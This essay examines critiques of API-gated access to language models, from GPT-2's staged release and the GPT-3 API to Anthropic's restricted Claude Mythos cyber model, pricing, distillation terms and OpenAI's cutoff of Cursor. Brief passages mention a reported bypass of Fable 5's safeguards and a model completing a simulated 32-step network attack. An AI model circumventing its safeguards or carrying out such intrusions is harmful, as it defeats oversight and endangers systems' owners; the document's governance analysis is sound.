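# Critiques of API-only access to language models: commercial control and barriers to independent research

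## How language models came to be offered through an API, and what critics objected to

API-only access, or API gating, means letting outsiders use a language model only through the provider's servers, on terms the provider sets and with access it can withdraw. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, adopted it in June 2020 for its GPT-3 models, and several other developers did the same. They charged for use of the models and gave safety as one of their reasons for not releasing them. Critics objected that the arrangement protected the developers' revenue and market position and kept outside researchers from examining the models properly.

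### Weights, and the path of a request

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* calls the model's "fundamental numerical parameters". During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the predictions. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights, which take up about six gigabytes at four bytes each. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, inspect it, retrain it and share it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Models whose weights anyone can download are called open-weight models, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, uses a similar definition, which requires that the weights be released openly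 to the public, by download or otherwise.

An API (application programming interface) is a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. A researcher might use one to test whether a model gives women and men different advice about asking for a pay rise. Her program sends the question over the internet to the provider's computers, where the model's weights are stored, along with a key that identifies her account and the name of the model she wants. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the company's reference page for programmers, says the input can be text, images or files. If she has built an application for other people, she can attach a code for each user, which helps OpenAI find individuals who may be breaking its rules. A request can also name one of what OpenAI describes as three access programmes for cybersecurity work, so the same request may face different limits depending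 on who sends it.

The provider's servers run the model and send back an answer, or a refusal with an explanation. The reply can include, on request, the probabilities the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word). Recent models also produce long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI can return this reasoning in encrypted form, so that a researcher's program can send it back with the next question, but the researcher cannot read it.

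An auditor who uses OpenAI's API on the default terms shows her test questions to the company she is testing. According to the late-2026 version of OpenAI's guide to customer data, the company logs API use by default for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where OpenAI judges this reasonably necessary to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the verdicts of classifiers, programs that sort text by whether it seems to break a rule. Customers need OpenAI's prior approval to keep their content out of the logs, and the company reserves the right to exclude particular models from that exemption for particular customers.

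Several of Anthropic's current Claude models come with safety classifiers that can decline a request independently of the model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer then receives an ordinary response that is marked as a refusal and names the policy area, and can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model. Anthropic also offers to resend the request automatically and note this in the reply. The note is important to anyone measuring a model's behaviour, who might otherwise attribute one model's answer to another. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records which model produced each reply, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

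### Levels of access

Auditors classify access by how much of a system an outsider can reach. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows the terms black-, grey- and white-box access from software testing and security, and adds two new ones.

Black-box access lets a researcher only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. For example, she can ask a question about a pay rise, swap "Maria" for "Mark" a thousand times, and count how often the answers differ. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, regardless of how the system works internally. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

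Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. If a model continues "The surgeon put down" with "his", the text alone doesn't show whether "her" was nearly as likely or very unlikely, but the token probabilities do. An API that returns them therefore provides slightly more than black-box access.

White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations (the intermediate values a network computes while it handles an input) and gradients (how much a result would shift if each number shifted a little), along with the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to continue its training on new examples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and found, as OpenAI reported, that the resulting models could write propaganda for each. A provider can also offer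 part of white-box access through a commercial API and withhold the rest. OpenAI's API, for example, let customers fine-tune on their own examples from the start.

De facto white-box access lets outsiders run any analysis on a model that someone else hosts, but doesn't let them copy its weights. For example, an auditor might use a locked-down computer at the developer's premises to trace which activations accompany false answers, then take her findings home.

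Outside-the-box access is access to the data, code, documentation and internal test results from a model's development and deployment. With the training data, an auditor can check whether it included the questions of a public exam. If it did, a high score on that exam may partly reflect memorization. Access to the weights can't replace this information, so Casper and colleagues list outside-the-box access separately from the other levels.

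### GPT-2 and the staged release

The dispute over withheld models began before OpenAI offered access through an API. On 14 February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It published only a technical paper, some code for generating text and a version less than a tenth of the full size, and withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company feared people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. The company called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work.

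Academics who worked on language reacted badly to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, many of them thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, was less dismissive. He estimated that ten rented servers with eight graphics processors each could train the model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps double that after trial and error. He thought withholding the model would give others a couple of months to prepare. After that, it would keep the model from small organisations and from people who might build defences, but would hardly hinder a foreign government with a disinformation budget. Asked whether OpenAI should release the model, he said he did not know.

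The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected mainly to how OpenAI handled the release. OpenAI had let a few journalists, but no independent academics, use the full model before the announcement. It had also published a list of general risks without rigorously assessing them, and outsiders could not study those risks or look for remedies. EFF rejected the comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher keeps quiet about a flaw until the vendor has fixed it, because in this case there was no vendor, no fix and no set date for disclosure. EFF demanded, at a minimum, full access for academic researchers.

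OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient article *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that research could progress sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse a released model, and that synthetic text had never been so easy to make.

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, a plan to publish larger versions of its model one after another, with time to study the effects of each, and to share the biggest ones early with selected partners. It released a version about a quarter of the full size that month and a half-size version in August. Other developers also began withholding models. According to OpenAI's timeline, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of Grover, a similar model.

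By August, others had rebuilt GPT-2. One of them, Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for work so easy to copy, but that it might set a valuable precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which included OpenAI, called staged release a useful experiment.

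OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) confirms. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This supports the critics less than it seems to, because until that day the public had only the smaller official versions and a few replicas, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. The partners' results were more informative. In a Cornell survey, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-sized version and 6.07 for the quarter-sized one. The last step of the release therefore added little to what a propagandist already had. OpenAI could learn this in advance only because it had let outsiders work with the model, which was roughly what EFF had asked for, though on a far smaller scale.

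But OpenAI still chose the partners. Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, recommended independent audits during a staged release, with a neutral board deciding who got early access. The board was meant partly to ensure that auditors would not seem to risk losing their access by sharing unflattering outputs.

### From the API to the joint recommendations

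OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020 with models from the GPT-3 family, which took text as input and returned text. The API began as a private beta limited to approved customers and uses. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, and OpenAI (2020) said that it would cut off harmful uses. The company said it chose an API because it would bring in income for research, because such large models were expensive to run, and because misuse would be easier to control. An academic programme accepted a very limited number of researchers; by September it had tens of thousands of applicants.

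OpenAI expanded public access to both GPT-2 and GPT-3 gradually, but only GPT-2's staged release included the weights. OpenAI released some of them at each stage and had released all of them by the last. It expanded access to GPT-3 by letting more customers use the model through an API on its own servers, and the plan it announced in 2020 did not include a stage for releasing the weights.

On 17 May 2022, four Stanford academics described how widely developers' release policies differed in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), written for the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The most open developers were EleutherAI, Meta, which made the downloadable model OPT-175B, and the BigScience project, which made another, BLOOM. OpenAI offered an API to the general public and Microsoft offered one to selected academics, while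 Google and DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models. API access was thus a middle position in 2022, since researchers could query GPT-3 but not Google's PaLM. The four academics thought it a problem that each developer set its policy alone, and proposed a review board to help decide which researchers should get access to what.

Sixteen days later, on 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, three companies that sold language models, published a page and a half of shared principles in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). The companies based the principles on their experience with APIs but hoped they would also apply to other forms of release. The recommendations are grouped under three headings.

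- **Prohibit misuse.** Providers should publish rules that forbid uses such as spam and fraud, and enforce them through measures like rate limits, content filters, approval of applications and monitoring.
- **Mitigate unintentional harm.** They should evaluate their models comprehensively, reduce bias in the training data and unsafe behaviour in the model, and document the weaknesses that remain.
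- **Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders.** They should build diverse teams and seek broad input, disclose publicly what they learn about safety and misuse, and treat the workers in their supply chain with respect.

Most of the enforcement measures under the first heading depend on the provider running the model, since a company cannot limit how often people use a file on their own computers. The third heading comes closest to the critics' concerns. Under it, the companies committed to publishing lessons and listening, but they made no commitment about who may study a model, at what level of access, or with what protection if the findings embarrass the provider. They included "comprehensive model evaluation" without specifying who should carry it out, so a provider could follow the whole text without ever admitting an outside auditor.

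Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied supporting statements, as did Percy Liang, the director of CRFM and first author of the May post. Liang commended the three companies for taking a first step as developers and added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

### Two charges that can come apart

Critics of API gating usually mix two claims that need different evidence. The first is that developers used safety as a pretext for a closed product that earned them money. The second is that gating, whatever the developer's motive, keeps independent researchers from doing work the public needs.

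GPT-2 shows that restricting access to a model can obstruct independent research even when the developer has no product to sell. In February 2019, OpenAI was not selling a GPT-2 product, so it had no sales to protect by citing safety, though some critics suspected it of seeking publicity. EFF still reasonably objected that outsiders had no means of studying the risks OpenAI had named.

If OpenAI had sold GPT-2 through an API only for the income, and had cited misuse because it sounded better, critics would have been right to call the misuse concern a pretext. But if it had also let any qualified academic run experiments on the weights, using machines under its own control, the charge that it obstructed research would have been much weaker. Liang and colleagues expressly describe such an arrangement as possible.

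A developer who sincerely believes the safety argument for a closed product can therefore still prevent researchers from running their experiments, and a generous research programme doesn't prove that the argument was honest. Judging whether safety was a pretext requires looking at what developers said, what they earned, and whether controlling access reduced misuse. Judging whether the API obstructed research requires looking at which studies outsiders tried to carry out and where the API stopped them.

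## Were the safety reasons a cover for commercial ones?

The bluntest accusation is that safety was a pretext for keeping a profitable model closed. Some critics make the milder claim that the developer cared about both safety and profit but stressed misuse in public. Others accept that the developer was sincere, but point out that people seldom look hard at a belief that suits their business.

Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an essay from June 2026, argues that Anthropic's safety reasons are sincere but also commercially convenient. AI companies spend heavily on models that cheaper rivals soon imitate, so they have a commercial need to get closer to their customers and collect data on how people use the models. The essay predicts that Anthropic will restrict its API as it does this and will cite safety, as it did when it began keeping all usage data from a new model for 30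 days, even for business customers to whom it had promised no retention. The essay argues that these explanations work because Anthropic believes them.

A company's public statements rarely settle whether its safety reasons were sincere, because it could publish the same statements either way. But if the company openly gives a commercial motive as well, that rules out the crudest form of the pretext charge, which is that it hid this motive.

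### What OpenAI said about its reasons

In a 2020 FAQ about its API, OpenAI gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models, and the first was commercial. It said that selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second reason was that the models were so expensive to run that few besides large companies could have benefited from them, whereas an API would make them available to smaller businesses. The third was the risk of misuse. OpenAI could not predict what people would do with the models, and with an API it could broaden access over time and adjust it if a use turned out to be harmful.

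Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was equally frank with the press. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) reports that he had said the company needed its for-profit arm, formed in 2019, to pay the enormous computing bills of large AI projects. Microsoft invested $1 billion around the same time and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling the technology. When the API launched, Altman borrowed Walt Disney's line about making money to make more movies.

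The order of OpenAI's list is weak evidence of how much each reason counted. It is more useful to ask which reasons would have been enough on their own to keep the weights private. Running costs would not have been enough. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, or about 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, so few organisations could have run it in 2020. That is a good reason to offer a hosted service, but OpenAI could have also published the weights, and small businesses would have lost nothing.

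Revenue explains the decision, since any cloud company with a copy of the model could have sold it without paying to train it. The risk of misuse also explains it, since OpenAI could not have withdrawn the copies. Because either reason would have been sufficient, the 2020 list doesn't show which one OpenAI would have followed if they had conflicted. The list fits mixed motives best, though OpenAI was open about the commercial one.

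OpenAI's emphasis had shifted a little by March 2024, when NTIA asked for views on models with widely available weights. In its reply, OpenAI (2024) quoted its revenue and misuse reasons from 2020 and left out the one about running costs. It gave revenue a single clause and devoted most of the remaining pages to risk. NTIA had asked about "dual-use" models, meaning those with both civilian and dangerous uses, which partly explains the imbalance. Still, the reply roughly fits a weak form of the pattern that the mixed-motives critics describe.

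In the same reply, OpenAI made an admission that helps the critics. People who hold a model's weights can often remove its safeguards, but OpenAI wrote that this had limited consequences for the time being, because even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky. Its own study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat had found no significant added risk. The safety case for keeping GPT-4's weights private in 2024 therefore rested on lesser harms and on uncertainty about what people would do with the weights, while the commercial case was as strong as ever.

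### Four tests of motive

Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, but they can check its conduct against four questions:

- Did the developer disclose its commercial reason?
- Does it widen access when the risk it named falls?
- Do its limits fall on dangerous uses, or on rivals?
- Does it let in trusted researchers who bring it no revenue?

The question about rivals became pressing in June 2026, when Anthropic made a new model less helpful for building advanced AI. *Behold Mythos!* recounts that Anthropic at first did this without telling users. The question about researchers dates back to 2020, when OpenAI ran a very small academic programme alongside its API.

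OpenAI disclosed its commercial motive, listing revenue first among its reasons in 2020 and citing it again in 2024. That disclosure clears the company only of deceit. Its financial interest could still have influenced its judgment about safety, so readers may want an independent assessment.

A better test of a developer's safety reasons is whether it widens access as the risk falls. OpenAI did so with GPT-2, but it had no GPT-2 sales to lose by publishing the weights.

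For GPT-3, the answer depends on the kind of access. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had ended the API's waiting list after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. By then it had stopped hundreds of actors, many of whom were doing things it had not prepared for. It had expected political disinformation, but it also found people generating spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had limited the length of outputs because it thought propagandists would want long articles, then learned from a pilot study that the limits had little effect on violations. OpenAI would have had little reason to run that study if misuse had been only a talking point.

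But more customers also meant more revenue, so a purely commercial company would have ended the waiting list too. OpenAI noticed that its safety work could also serve its commercial interests. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow the user's intentions, began as research on long-term safety, but customers greatly preferred it to the original. Rate limits meant to curb spam also helped customers control their spending. OpenAI presented these as happy coincidences and conceded that they would not always occur. They make its motives harder to infer, because a company gives up little by adopting a safety measure that helps sell its product.

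OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's weights is the informative case, because releasing them would have cost it money. In July 2022 the BigScience project let anyone download BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, about as many as GPT-3. After that, keeping GPT-3's weights private did much less to hinder propagandists and spammers. In 2024 OpenAI told NTIA that even its best models were not especially risky. It cited CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, as examples of weights it had released. It had published GPT-2's weights because it had seen no serious misuse, but it described no similar step for GPT-3.

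OpenAI's stated reason in 2020 for not releasing GPT-3 was that it could not take back a model that turned out to be harmful. By 2024 it had nearly four years of evidence about how people misused the model. OpenAI could fairly answer that publishing an old model would have brought the public little, since others had released similar ones, but that argument is about benefits, not harm. On the second test, then, OpenAI widened access when that brought in money, but not when it would have given away a product. This suggests that by 2024 the worry about harm was no longer what kept GPT-3 closed, though it may have been sincere in 2020.

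### The case for access that can be withdrawn

The strongest defence of API gating does not depend on anyone's motives. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, set it out in 2022 as "structured access", which means controlled interaction with a model that lets the developer monitor, limit and revoke use. Nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose language model, and some harmful ones come to light only after release. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see those uses, close the accounts and tighten the filters, but it can do none of this if the weights are public. It can also correct a mistaken decision to keep a model closed by publishing it later, whereas it cannot undo a mistaken release.

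The safety argument for API-only access holds even if a company makes it for selfish reasons, so proving a commercial motive would not refute it. The same argument would hold for a charity with nothing to sell.

OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. With the weights, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. The example shows that monitoring catches real adversaries. It is weaker evidence that restricting access protected the victims, because OpenAI did not say how much the models had helped the hackers, and a group that loses its account can look for another model.

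Shevlane's argument is strongest when a model is new and nobody knows how people will abuse it. It weakens once the developer has watched the model in use for years, or once others have published something equivalent. It also leaves open who should be able to switch off access. Someone has to keep the weights secure so that use can be monitored and access revoked, but the same party doesn't also have to sell the model and decide alone who may study it. OpenAI itself compared early warnings and limited API deployment to responsible disclosure of security flaws, but secrecy in responsible disclosure is temporary, so the comparison works only if the API restriction also ends.

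### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), it gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services and the security firm CrowdStrike, through Project Glasswing. They were to find and repair weaknesses before attackers did. Just Security reported that Anthropic also included non-profit open-source security groups and committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations.

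Commentators immediately compared Claude Mythos to GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* found real evidence of danger this time, whereas much of the industry had been skeptical in 2019. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, wrote that OpenAI had acted because it did not know what GPT-2 could do, while Anthropic claimed to know exactly what Mythos could do. Anthropic could also answer EFF's objection that GPT-2's risks had no vendor and no fix, because software flaws have both and many of the vendors were in Project Glasswing. Schneier on Security therefore called the restriction, in many respects, the responsible disclosure that security researchers had long wanted.

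As evidence for the stated reason, Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. Mythos also produced 181 usable attacks from a set of flaws it had found in Firefox, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model.

These are the company's own figures, but outsiders supplied some confirmation. According to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities the model had identified, and organisations with early access had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in all. Leodex also reported, at second hand, that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had watched Mythos complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network without human help. Mozilla's number is the hardest to dismiss, because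 its engineers had to judge that the flaws were worth fixing. UK AISI's test is closer to a real attack, but success on a simulated network doesn't show that the model would succeed against a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

This evidence shows that the danger was real, but a company can still have other reasons for how it responds. Some analysts told Fortune (2026) that limited releases like this had more to do with marketing and hype. Most of the analysts agreed that AI's hacking abilities had become dangerous, but added that models already on sale to the public could carry out sophisticated attacks, sometimes in minutes. If so, restricting one more model removed only part of the threat.

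Anthropic had commercial reasons to want attention. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the company was valued at around $380 billion and reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning that a model is too powerful to release also advertises its maker. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that organisations spent two months lobbying for access, and concluded that selective access let AI companies make money from hacking tools while keeping them away from criminals.

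Romero replies that Anthropic was giving up a great deal of revenue by not selling its best model to everyone, and so must have had a good reason. This is an argument against the theory that Anthropic wanted quick sales. It is a weaker argument against the publicity theory, since a company about to list its shares may gain more from its reputation than from a few months of revenue. The list of partners doesn't settle the question either, because Microsoft and Amazon would have been on it whether the motive was safety or commercial gain. They are commercial partners of Anthropic, but they also run much of the software and the data centres that an attacker would target.

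**Computing cost.** Anthropic may also have limited access because it could not yet afford to serve the model widely. Nolan suggested that Mythos might be both too dangerous and too expensive to sell at scale, and cited early estimates that it could cost participants about five times as much as Opus, Anthropic's previous top model. In June, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale at twice the price of Opus. Cost was therefore not a lasting obstacle, though it may have been one in April if Anthropic made the model cheaper to run between then and June. But cost can't explain why Anthropic wanted security teams as its first users, or why it later blocked hacking requests in particular, since a company short of computers could have charged more or rationed use.

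Fear of imitation is one possible commercial reason to restrict access. A rival that can query a model freely can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, and limiting access to a short list of approved partners is good protection against it. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, probably including AI laboratories that trained on its models' responses.

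Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied in October 2026 that distillation was a serious commercial threat. As the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), he worried more that a copy would inherit dangerous abilities without the safeguards. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his worry follows from the stated reason for withholding Mythos, because restricting a hacking tool achieves little if someone can cheaply train an unrestricted imitation. Since blocking distillation protects both the public and the company's market, no test can separate the two motives.

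### What happened when Anthropic widened access

Mythos is a better test of widening access than GPT-3 was, because Anthropic had announced a condition for it. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company said in April that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, but would first refine new safeguards on its less powerful Opus models. It extended the restricted programme to more than 200 companies and governments in early June, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

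Fable 5 and the still-restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. They differ in their safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the system passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that it had set the filters cautiously and that they would also divert some legitimate security work. The limits on distillation and on help with building advanced AI also held back rivals. The other limits covered dangerous abilities, and Anthropic released the model to the public once it had filters for them. This is roughly what Anthropic had promised and what one would expect if the cybersecurity worry was sincere.

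A more suspicious reading of the timing is that commercial pressure made Anthropic release the model too early, which is nearly the opposite of the usual charge. On 1 June, eight days before the release, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for its share sale (Anthropic, 2026), and a company about to sell shares has good reason to get its best product on the market.

Events gave the suspicion some support. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that on 12 June Amazon told the White House about a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could practically comply only by shutting down both models for everyone. It objected that the demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Stratechery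 addressed the cynics' question of why Anthropic had released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. The episode also supports Shevlane's point about revocation, since no one could have recalled downloaded weights after a filter failed.

In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and, by waiting until June to release them, had probably given up much of a lead of several months over its competitors. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, lists this among nine decisions that Amodei said had hurt the company commercially. How much of the lead the delay used up depends on when Anthropic would otherwise have released the models. iXBT reports that Anthropic planned to release them in February, whereas Constantin says only that they existed by then. Developers normally test a new model before they sell it, so if Anthropic only had the models in February,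 part of the four months was ordinary preparation.

Outsiders can't check this, because the only record of the original schedule is Anthropic's. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical software blog techtrenches.dev, made the same complaint about a later decision to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. The post accepted that Anthropic had delayed something, because the company had also reported a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus, as quoted in the post, warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

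A company that used safety purely as sales talk would hardly describe it to shareholders as a cost. Yet Mowshowitz, a commentator who writes at length about AI risk, thought Anthropic was using its S-1 filing to play down both the dangers and its willingness to pay for safety, in order to look like a normal company (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). A week earlier, Amodei had replied to a safety advocate by emphasising how much the company had sacrificed. This is a variant of the mixed-motives explanation, since Anthropic stressed safety to one audience and played it down to another. Mixed motives are also part of how Anthropic is set up. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and the public benefit named in its charter.

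The restriction on Mythos gave software owners more time to fix flaws, though probably not much. The Stimson Center cited an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. In October, six months after the April announcement, Anthropic itself said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. According to Just Security, software owners often take weeks or months to install a fix after its release, so even a few months' head start was useful to them. Although the Stimson Center opposes this kind of gating as a long-term policy because it concentrates power in a few companies, it conceded that a temporary limit may have been right for the first model of its kind. But each month that comparable weights are free to download weakens the cybersecurity reason for restricting Mythos-class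 models, much as BLOOM weakened OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-3.

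## How gating gives a provider commercial control

A provider that keeps a model on its own servers sets the price for using it. The provider also decides which companies get better terms, what customers may build with the model, how much of its output they see, and when the service ends. Competition between providers limits most of these powers, but it does little to help someone who needs a particular model.

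### Charging by the token

API providers usually charge for each token of input and output. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, an auditor who sends the model 100,000 questions of 500 tokens each, and gets 1,000 tokens back each time, pays $500 for the questions and $5,000 for the answers. Running the study ten times to see how much the answers vary would cost her $55,000. If she had the weights, she would pay only for the computers, though a large model needs expensive ones.

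Charging by usage lets a developer recover the cost of training. VentureBeat cited an estimate that GPT-3 cost more than $12 million to train, and reported that OpenAI gave approved customers their first two months of API access free. Because OpenAI kept the weights private, it did not have to match a cloud company's price for the same model.

The provider also chooses which models stay on sale. In June 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI's standard prices for these models and for the replacements it recommends. At those prices, one run of the auditor's study would cost:

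| Model being shut down | Cost of the study | Recommended replacement | Cost of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $1,062.50 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $1,100 |
| GPT-5 mini | $212.50 | GPT-6.1 Terra | $550 |
| GPT-5 nano | $42.50 | GPT-6 Luna | $55 |
| o3 | $900 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $1,100 |

Most of the increases are modest, and the newer models are more capable. Customers of GPT-5 mini would pay over two and a half times as much, but TecAdmin suggests they first try Luna, which is cheaper than their old model and may be good enough. Customers who fine-tuned one of the retiring models have a bigger problem, because their versions stop working on the same day and they cannot move them elsewhere while OpenAI holds the weights.

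Rival providers restrain prices to some extent. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, noted in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (Interconnects) that Fable 5 was still cheaper than OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Pro. A company that wants help with its software can switch between the two, but an auditor who wants to know whether Fable 5 treats job applicants fairly can't learn that from a cheaper model, so she has to pay Anthropic's price or give up the study.

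### Microsoft's exclusive licence

In September 2020, three months after the API opened, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other customers could still send requests to the model through the API, but only Microsoft could build the model itself into its products.

Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 mattered most to rival software companies. They could buy the model's outputs through OpenAI's API, on OpenAI's terms, but could not license the model itself. The licence did not directly reduce researchers' access, because the API stayed open to those OpenAI approved.

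Safety can justify giving a model to very few organisations, since each extra copy could be stolen. Exclusivity is harder to justify on safety grounds alone, because it shuts out a second company even if its security is just as good. The commercial explanation fits this decision better, since exclusivity is valuable to the company that buys it. The licence also shows that OpenAI had options between the API and full publication, because it was willing to let an outside organisation work with the model itself under a contract.

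An exclusive licence loses much of its value once someone else releases a comparable model, as BigScience did with BLOOM less than two years later.

### Terms against competing models

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and OpenAI has a similar rule. A company would break such a rule by training its own model on Claude's solutions to thousands of programming problems. The rule may also affect academics, because a university group that trains a small model on a gated model's answers and publishes it for free has arguably made a competitor. The provider decides first whether the group broke the rule, since it can close the group's account without going to court.

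These terms bind only the people who agree to them. If a customer posts a million of a model's answers online and a stranger trains another model on them, the provider has no contract with the stranger to enforce. The provider would need some other legal claim, and copyright infringement is a doubtful one because US law requires a human author for copyright.

A provider can enforce its terms, even against its own customers, only if it notices a breach and acts on it. Elon Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), which adds that xAI has similar terms. The share of revenue that Anthropic attributes to customers who break its terms suggests that such breaches are common.

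The rules therefore mainly restrain people who keep their promises. A university with a legal department will probably avoid a project that might break a provider's terms, while a well-funded laboratory may take the risk. This is a problem for the safety argument, because the careless developers a provider most wants to slow down are also likely to ignore its terms.

### Withholding part of the output

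A provider can also make copying harder by returning less of a model's output, for example by encrypting its reasoning, as OpenAI does. If a model solves a mathematics problem in forty steps and the customer sees only the answer, a rival can't train on the steps.

Lambert suspects that written reasoning is disproportionately useful for training other models, and that leading developers work hard to stop people from extracting it but cannot fully succeed. He thinks reasoning models tend so strongly to print their reasoning that a provider that suppressed it completely would make its own product much less intelligent. He presents this as a guess, and complains that Anthropic has published too little about how rivals copy its models for anyone to check.

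Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts paying customers, because a programmer whose application gives a wrong answer can't read the steps that led to it and has to guess at the cause. Amodei's worry about copies without safeguards is a reason to hide the reasoning from the public, but a much weaker reason to hide it from an auditor who has agreed not to train on it. A provider that also hides it from such auditors would need a different justification.

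### Withdrawing access from Cursor

A provider can control a customer most directly by cutting off its access. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming tool whose users could choose between models from several developers. SpaceX, a direct rival of OpenAI that had absorbed xAI in February, had just bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

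SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. OpenAI cited xAI's violation and said that Twitter, now also part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company. It also said it had a new level of accountability for how people used Astra, its upcoming model. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor let it cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed and proposed to end the service on 12 November. Until then Cursor could keep the existing models but would get no new ones.

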